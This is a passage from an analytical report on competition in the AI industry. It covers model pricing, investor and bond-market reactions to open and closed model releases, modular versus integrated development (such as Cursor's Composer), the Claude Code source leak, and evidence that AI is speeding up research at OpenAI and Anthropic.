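These averages reflect both price changes and customers' moves to cheaper models, so they can fall even if no developer cuts its prices. As an invented example, suppose closed models always cost $6 per million tokens and open ones $1. If open models' share of tokens rises from 31 to 78 percent, as it did on OpenRouter, the average price falls 53 percent, from $4.45 to $2.10.

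List prices are more revealing, and at the frontier they have not fallen steadily. When DeepSeek released R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens, OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. By November 2025 OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5, but in the summer of 2026 it charged $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. Kimi K3, an open rival a few months behind, cost $15, so the strongest closed models sold for two to three times its price.

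The price of older capabilities has fallen sharply. Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Demirer and colleagues found an even larger fall, of roughly a thousandfold, for the capabilities that were the best available in 2023. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed about the same over the period they studied, because customers kept moving to better models.

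Open models therefore seem to limit what a developer can charge for last year's abilities much more than the premium it can charge for its newest ones. This benefits a company that stays even a few months ahead. Among Ramp's customers, the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October 2026, slightly more than in September. A developer that stopped improving would probably lose its premium within a year.

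None of these studies separates the effect of openness from the effects of competition among closed developers and more efficient chips and software. Open models have a distinctive advantage in that a customer who dislikes one host's price can take the same model elsewhere. DeepSeek tested this in August 2026 when it raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in list prices for an open model.

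In 2025, open models put pressure on prices but won a fairly small share of the market. Demirer and colleagues found that this share stayed below 30 percent of tokens. On the marketplaces where switching is easiest, open models now account for most usage, while closed developers keep the tasks for which customers will pay most. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, had already found that customers used expensive closed models for valuable tasks and cheap open ones for bulk work.

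### Healthy competition or a future consolidation

In November 2026 the trade association CCIA, whose members have included Google, Amazon and Meta, published *Generative AI* (2026), a study it had commissioned from the consultancy RBB Economics. The study cites sharply falling prices, frequent changes of leader and start-ups earning most of the new revenue from applications. It concludes that the evidence is consistent with effective competition, and that governments should watch the market but hold back from broad regulation.

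The sponsor has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but independent studies support the first two points. The third is less relevant to whether one developer dominates, because a start-up that sells an application may depend entirely on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model. The leader can also change often in a market that only a few very rich companies can enter. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, so a newcomer can still grow quickly, but few newcomers have anything like its computing power.

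Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a future crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. If a company that had borrowed heavily for data centres went bankrupt, one with profits from advertising or software could buy its chips and hire its staff cheaply. In December 2025 Wheeler said that three companies already controlled two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

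Falling prices, which the study for CCIA treats as reassuring, could also help cause the crash on which Wheeler's forecast depends. Kharazian found that businesses' AI spending grew by only 1.65 percent in October, and OpenRouter reports that spending has lagged behind token use since early that month. If this continues, developers with huge fixed costs may struggle to pay them. The present data can neither confirm nor refute Wheeler's forecast, because the crash has not happened and a market can be fiercely competitive shortly before most competitors fail.

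Open weights would make such a consolidation less complete, since an open model stays available after its developer goes bankrupt. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open models could be the assets that survive a crash and support later innovation. But the surviving models would soon fall behind if only one or two companies could afford to train new ones.

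Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four possible markets, depending on whether models become interchangeable and how much money it takes to build one. The current valuations of the leading AI laboratories would be justified in only one of the four, where models stay distinct and cost a lot to develop. Chip makers and owners of computing power do well in all four. Investors who pay those valuations are in effect betting on a concentrated market, though they could be wrong.

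### How investors reacted to DeepSeek and Kimi

Share prices are also evidence of what investors expect. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but investors' main reaction came a week later, after people had tried the model and read about its costs. Between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent, an index of semiconductor companies by 9.1 percent, and the broad S&P 500 index by only 1.5 percent.

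Taboga thinks investors were reacting mainly to R1's low cost. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run for the underlying model, though some analysts doubted its claims of efficiency. If developers could train and run good models so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips. The companies that buy those chips did much better than Nvidia that day. Microsoft fell 2.1 percent and Alphabet 4.2 percent, but Meta rose 1.9 percent.

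The fear about chips was wrong, at least over the following year. Taboga notes that Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper models led people to use many more tokens, and reasoning models and agents needed more tokens for each task.

Investors reacted differently to Kimi K3 in July 2026. Nvidia's shares fell by 4.6 percent over two days. Shares in Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese rivals of Kimi K3's developer, fell by 35 and 17 percent. Contracts that track the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were then private companies, fell by 1.8 and 5 percent. These contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges with few participants, so their prices are less reliable than share prices.

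Taboga thinks Kimi K3 threatened companies that sold a similar model and had little else to offer. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models but have large other businesses, fell by only about 1 percent. If he is right, a strong open model may harm other followers more than it harms the leaders. That would complicate the argument that openness limits dominance, because each new open model could weaken some of the competitors that keep the leader's prices down.

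The evidence covers only two short periods, and other news affected share prices in both. Companies were reporting earnings both times. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip makers in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga therefore reports the price changes without claiming that they measure the models' effect.

### What bond yields may reveal

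Björkegren looked for a reaction in the bond market, across many more releases. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying it at today's price. In theory, long-term yields should rise if people expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, since in both cases they have less reason to save. But the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found in 2025 that yields on American government bonds fell around major AI releases, nearly all of them closed.

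Björkegren added more open models, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025 (23 open and 24 closed). He tracked yields from 15 trading days before each announcement to 15 trading days after it. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open release. Across all releases, the effects roughly cancelled out.

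Many of the windows overlap, so he also used a regression that adds together the effects of neighbouring releases and allows for the general trend in yields. The pattern remained, and it also appeared in corporate bonds and, more weakly, in inflation-protected bonds. Whether a model was open mattered more than how good it was or how far it was behind the frontier, and Chinese open models had much the same effect as other open models.

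Björkegren offers several possible explanations. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to change how quickly companies adopt it. After an open release, companies may also borrow more to build their own systems, which would push yields up without any change in beliefs about growth.

The difference between open and closed releases and the fall around closed ones are the most precise findings. In some tests, the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the existing trend. The method also assumes that developers choose their release dates independently of anything else that moves bond yields. The 47 windows of 31 trading days fall within less than three years, so the average day is in about two of them, and inflation and interest rates also changed greatly in those years.

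Even if the releases did move yields, that would be only indirect evidence about dominance. Investors who expected slower growth after a closed release would push yields down whether they thought one developer would take all the profits or ten would share them.

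## How AI software is produced, and whether the gains stay in one company

Several companies with billions of dollars to spend still cannot build a model as good as Anthropic's and OpenAI's best. Part of the reason is that, although anyone can download much of the software for making models, the rest exists only inside a few companies, where AI now does a growing share of the research.

### From raw text to a finished product

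A developer starts by collecting web pages, books and code. It removes duplicates and low-quality text, then decides how much of each kind of text to use. Engineers write training code that spreads the work over thousands of chips and recovers when some fail. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in this text.

Later training turns the predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepSeek's R1. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest. The developer tests the model for ability and dangerous behaviour. Engineers then work out how to run it quickly and cheaply for many customers, which they call serving, and build it into a product such as a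 chatbot or coding tool.

| Stage | Shared tools and knowledge | What developers usually build or keep in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Common Crawl's public archive of web pages, open cleaning tools | The final mixture, licensed text, examples written by experts |
| Training code | PyTorch, begun at Meta, and JAX, from Google | Code that coordinates thousands of chips |
| Pretraining | Published network designs | Exact settings, records of failed runs |
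| Later training | Published methods such as DeepSeek's for R1 | Practice tasks, grading systems, feedback from users |
| Testing | Public benchmarks | Private tests |
| Serving | vLLM and SGLang, open programs for running models | Versions adapted to the company's own models and chips |
| Products | Open standards for connecting models to other software | The harness, the design, relations with customers |

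This division is approximate because closed developers disclose little about their own software. The shared tools cannot give one company a lead, because its rivals have them too. They also make it cheaper for a new laboratory to enter the field, since it doesn't have to write its own equivalent of PyTorch.

Outsiders can easily mistake in-house engineering for spending on hardware. Chips keep getting faster, and developers keep spreading the work over more of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers must therefore keep improving their code just to use the same fraction of the chips' top speed. Because that fraction stays the same, a developer seems to have bought more chips without improving its software. A rival with the same chips but worse code would get less out of them.

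### Combining parts or making everything

In integrated production, a company makes all the main parts of its product itself, while in modular production it combines parts that other companies make. The management scholar Clayton Christensen argued that integrated companies do better while a product is not yet good enough for its customers, because they can adjust the parts to work better together. Once the product is good enough, companies that assemble standard parts tend to win on price and flexibility. If only integrated companies can make frontier AI, very few companies will have the money and skill to make it.

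OpenAI's description of its own work suggests that the work is integrated. Its September post *Research acceleration* (2026) says that researchers must design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch faults during training and fit it into the main training run. Failure at any one of these steps can hold up the rest.

Cursor took the modular route. Barabander and Fox write in *The API War*, an essay for the investment firm Variant, that Cursor's coding tool once ran entirely on OpenAI's models. In March 2026 Cursor released its own model, Composer 2. Sasha Rush confirms in *A technical report on Composer 2*, published on Cursor's website, that the company trained it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

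The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. Cursor first continued pretraining K2.5 on a code-heavy mixture of data. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the software its customers use. A third company, Fireworks AI, supplied the platform for running the model and for the reinforcement learning.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 the same way in May. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the model came third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, at a standard price of $2.50 per million output tokens. *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85 percent of the total computing power. If that total includes Moonshot's original training of K2.5, Cursor used more than five times as much computing power as Moonshot had. Starting from K2.5 still saved Cursor from designing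 a trillion-parameter model and paying for the failed experiments along the way.

Cursor also had a popular coding tool, which Moonshot lacked. Cursor's *Composer* page describes using real users' reactions as a reward signal and releasing improved versions several times a day. The company also used earlier Composer models to set up the practice environments for training later ones. A company can therefore get some of the benefits of user feedback, and of using AI to build AI, without making its own base model.

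Cursor still depends on whoever makes its base model. Rush reports that better pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning, so a weak base would have held Cursor back. Switching bases isn't simple either. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 in April, yet Composer 2.5 used K2.5, perhaps because Cursor would have had to repeat much of its own training. Modular companies also don't always stay modular. SpaceX, which owns xAI and so trains its own frontier models, has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build.

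Barabander and Fox predict that the leading laboratories will restrict access to their best models, because a customer can build a business on those models and then become a competitor, as Cursor did. Cursor was earning about $2 billion a year by then, so turning such customers away would be expensive.

### A few big ideas or many small ones

Whether one company can pull ahead depends partly on whether AI improves in large or small steps. Hanson calls innovation "lumpy" when a few big ideas provide most of the gains, and he expected AI to be no lumpier than other fields. He later pointed out that a few papers in every field receive far more citations than the rest, but that the spread relative to the field's average looks much the same in computer science as elsewhere. Citation data cover only published work, though, and laboratories leave much of what they learn unpublished.

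Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by the computing power it saves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts software as better if it reaches the same capability with less training compute. A method that needs a quarter of the calculations is a fourfold gain.

On this measure, progress looks lumpier than Hanson expected. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises experiments that tested many well-known innovations. Most brought small gains, and together they reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. When the researchers extrapolated to large models, two changes accounted for 91 percent of the total gain, which they later revised to 88 percent. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. The other was a better rule for dividing a computing budget between model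 size and the amount of training text, which DeepMind published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla.

Both changes are worth more to a developer with more computing power. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer is about six times as efficient as the LSTM in a tiny training run of 10^15 calculations, and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. At the scale of the original transformer in 2017, the researchers extrapolate that it is about 91 times as efficient. Google published the design for everyone, but those with the most chips gained the most from it. This is close to what Bostrom expected of shared algorithms.

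The two largest ideas in the study were public, so they gave no company a lasting lead. A study of published methods cannot show how many large ideas companies have kept secret. It may also miss gradual improvements in data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that few recent algorithms have had a massive effect, and that the main exception is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In its author's experience, better data mattered far more than most new algorithms. Better data tends to come from thousands of small decisions about what to include.

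Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated the number. *My picture of the present in AI* likewise attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress to algorithms. Yet the computing power used for the best models has also grown by a factor of thousands over the longer history of language models. If a method works well only at large scale, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the method and the computing power.

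Many small improvements are harder to copy than one big idea. Fifty improvements of 3 percent each make a developer about 4.4 times as efficient. A rival could copy a single idea worth that much by reading one paper, but to copy all fifty improvements it would have to learn about each one. Hiring an engineer who knew ten of them would raise its efficiency by only about a third. Some would not work for the rival at all, because their inventors had fitted them to particular data and chips. Many would never have been written down, because developers rarely publish papers on things like a slightly better way to filter web pages.

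But it is also hard to pull far ahead through small improvements. Suppose two equally rich laboratories each try a hundred ideas, and each idea has an even chance of adding 3 percent. Each laboratory will find about fifty that work, though not the same fifty, and they will typically finish within about 20 percent of each other. If the same total gain came instead from one idea that each had an even chance of finding, only one laboratory would find it half the time, and the gap would then be more than fourfold.

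A poorer laboratory that can afford to try only fifty of the hundred ideas will end up about half as efficient as its richer rivals. Progress through many small steps therefore seems to favour a group of rich companies that stay at a fairly similar level, and makes it hard for anyone else to join them.

Among smaller models, some developers get up to 61 times as much from their chips as others, which suggests that private know-how matters. But efficiency also varies widely between models from the same developer, so much of the gap between developers may not come from know-how that a company can reuse.

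### What the Claude Code leak gave away

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. A routine update included a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct about half a million lines. Anthropic blamed human error and said that no customer data had leaked. Programmers copied the code within hours, and it soon spread too widely for Anthropic to recall.

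Competitors had Claude Code's harness, so they could study how Anthropic words its instructions to Claude, how the program handles long sessions and when it asks for permission. They could also see unreleased features. They did not get Claude's weights, its training data or the code that trained it, so they still needed a model to use the program.

Some of this was less secret than it seemed, because OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their own command-line coding agents. A rival could connect Anthropic's harness to another model, but the combination would probably work less well because that model wouldn't have been trained to use the harness. Cursor trained its Composer model in an imitation of Cursor's own tool so that the model would learn to use it well.

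The leak did Anthropic no obvious harm. In October, more of Ramp's business customers were paying Anthropic than any other developer, though this is weak evidence because Anthropic might have grown even faster without the leak. Leaked training code would probably have helped a rival much more, since the rival could have seen which of many options Anthropic had chosen. Even then, the rival would have needed the chips and the data, and could seldom have learned from the code why Anthropic had rejected the alternatives.

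What happened to the code afterwards may matter more than its contents. Within a day, one programmer was using AI to rewrite the program in another language. Copyright has long let companies write their own version of a rival's software if they could put in the months of work. AI has greatly reduced the work required. But it is doubtful whether the law would treat a rewrite as independent when its maker had the original code.

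### Measuring AI's help with research

In its September post, OpenAI sorts the work of its coding agents using a list from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. Code was the largest category at the start of the year, and help with technical problems and monitoring of training runs grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a tiny part. One team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers because so few people still came.

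OpenAI gave success rates in a second post, *Research acceleration* (2026), in November. It estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for serving models.

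OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. Suppose, for example, that agents succeed at 5 percent of hard tasks and 50 percent of easy ones. If 60 percent of the tasks are hard, the overall success rate is 23 percent. If researchers then keep most hard tasks for themselves, so that only 10 percent of the delegated tasks are hard, the rate rises to 45.5 percent even though the agents are no better. The real agents have surely improved, but the figures don't show how much of the doubling comes from that improvement.

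Even a large saving on some tasks may speed up the whole project only modestly. If coding takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Most of the remaining time then goes to work that agents cannot do.

Researchers' own impressions are not a reliable measure of how much AI helps them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment in early 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. A larger experiment with newer tools gave no clear answer because many developers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI (METR, 2026). If those who gain the most from AI stay away, the experiment will understate its benefits. OpenAI's researchers are also attached to their agents. In a survey of 101 people, the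 median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months, though the choice was hypothetical, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

The best evidence on the overall pace of research comes from Anthropic. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the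 acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

Most of the evidence behind these conclusions is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The removals also suggest that Anthropic thinks even a description of its research progress could help rivals.

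Companies also have some freedom in how they present such results. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

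OpenAI and Anthropic each compare their own work now with their own earlier work, so these measurements can't show whether either company is pulling ahead of its rivals. A company whose research has become twice as fast gains nothing on a rival whose research has sped up just as much. Finding out who is ahead would require measuring several developers in the same way, but so far each has used its own definitions. OpenAI's 46 percent, for example, does not measure the same thing as Anthropic's 26 percent, which is the share of its research and development work that Anthropic says Claude led in August. By "led", Anthropic means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings.

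### A sudden improvement in pretraining

In November OpenAI released a record of its pretraining loss, which other companies can at least imitate. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Perplexity is another way to express this, and a perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and admitted that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. He thought shared safety standards were worth giving them that information.

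In Cotra and Denain (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI makes as much progress in a little over seven weeks as it used to make in a year. METR calculated the trend from 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

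If AI research caused this, the leader may have found a way to keep speeding up. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once and used computing power it already had. This fits the older data, which show that OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). If gw is right, the fast rate should not last, because a backlog of research can be cleared only once.

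Part of the change may not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and the company concedes that its sample of test text is small. Broader measures of ability also show no similar jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR tentatively explained this gap by suggesting that models differ in how well they use extra output to improve their answers.

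Loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. The two companies' losses cannot be compared directly, because they depend on the test text and on how each developer divides text into tokens, but the curves do show that OpenAI is not the only company improving.

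### Keeping the better model at home

A developer can use a new model in its own research before anyone else can buy it. If the model runs experiments well, the developer finishes its next model sooner, and that model helps even more with the one after it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about three and a half months before ordinary customers could buy a similar model. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the best internal models could complete tasks of almost two hours with 80 percent reliability, when the best public models could complete tasks of a little over an hour.

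In the takeoff model in Gan's paper, such feedback could widen a leader's advantage in capability even if its lead in time stayed the same. A leader working at full speed needs 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on Gan's scale of capability, but it covers the second half in only about three of those months, because better AI speeds up research and computing power keeps growing. Gan's equations imply that a follower that stayed exactly six months behind would trail by 0.06 at the start and by about 0.7 at the end, a gap twelve times as large. These results depend on Gan's assumption that research becomes ten times as productive along the way.

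Limited computing power may prevent anything so extreme. Agents can suggest thousands of experiments, but the experiments need chips to run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress. OpenAI's September post reports that new security rules in August cut the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. When experiments are already waiting for chips, more chips help more than more ideas do. Gan assumes that even chips have diminishing returns, with four times as many only doubling the speed of research.

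Research also gets harder as people use up the easy improvements, though there is little sign of this yet. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further. But METR was looking at research that had become about twice as fast, mostly on tasks with clear answers, so its findings are weak evidence of what would happen at ten times the speed.

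The leader's advantage also depends on which AI its rivals can use. Suppose two companies start level, and the leader's private AI doubles its research speed. After a year, a rival with no AI would be a year's work behind, measured at the original pace. If the rival could buy a slightly older AI that made it 1.7 times as fast, it would be only about 3.6 months' work behind by the same measure, and could do that work in about two months. At present nearly every developer has access to AI that is close to the best, so the second case is much nearer the truth. That would change if a company kept its strongest models to itself for long enough.

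AI also makes imitation easier. An agent can turn a published method into working code, rewrite a leaked program or set up a training environment, as the Composer models did for Cursor. Catching up was already easier than leading. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the computing power needed to match an existing model may fall sixtyfold in a year. A commenter objects that the figure relies on models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose makers used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Matching GPT, Claude or Gemini with less computing power would be harder.

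Agents cannot copy work that a company keeps hidden, though, and they are starting to contribute to that work. In the cases they discussed, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining. Rivals can buy Codex and use it on the same problems, but they cannot give it OpenAI's records of which experiments failed.
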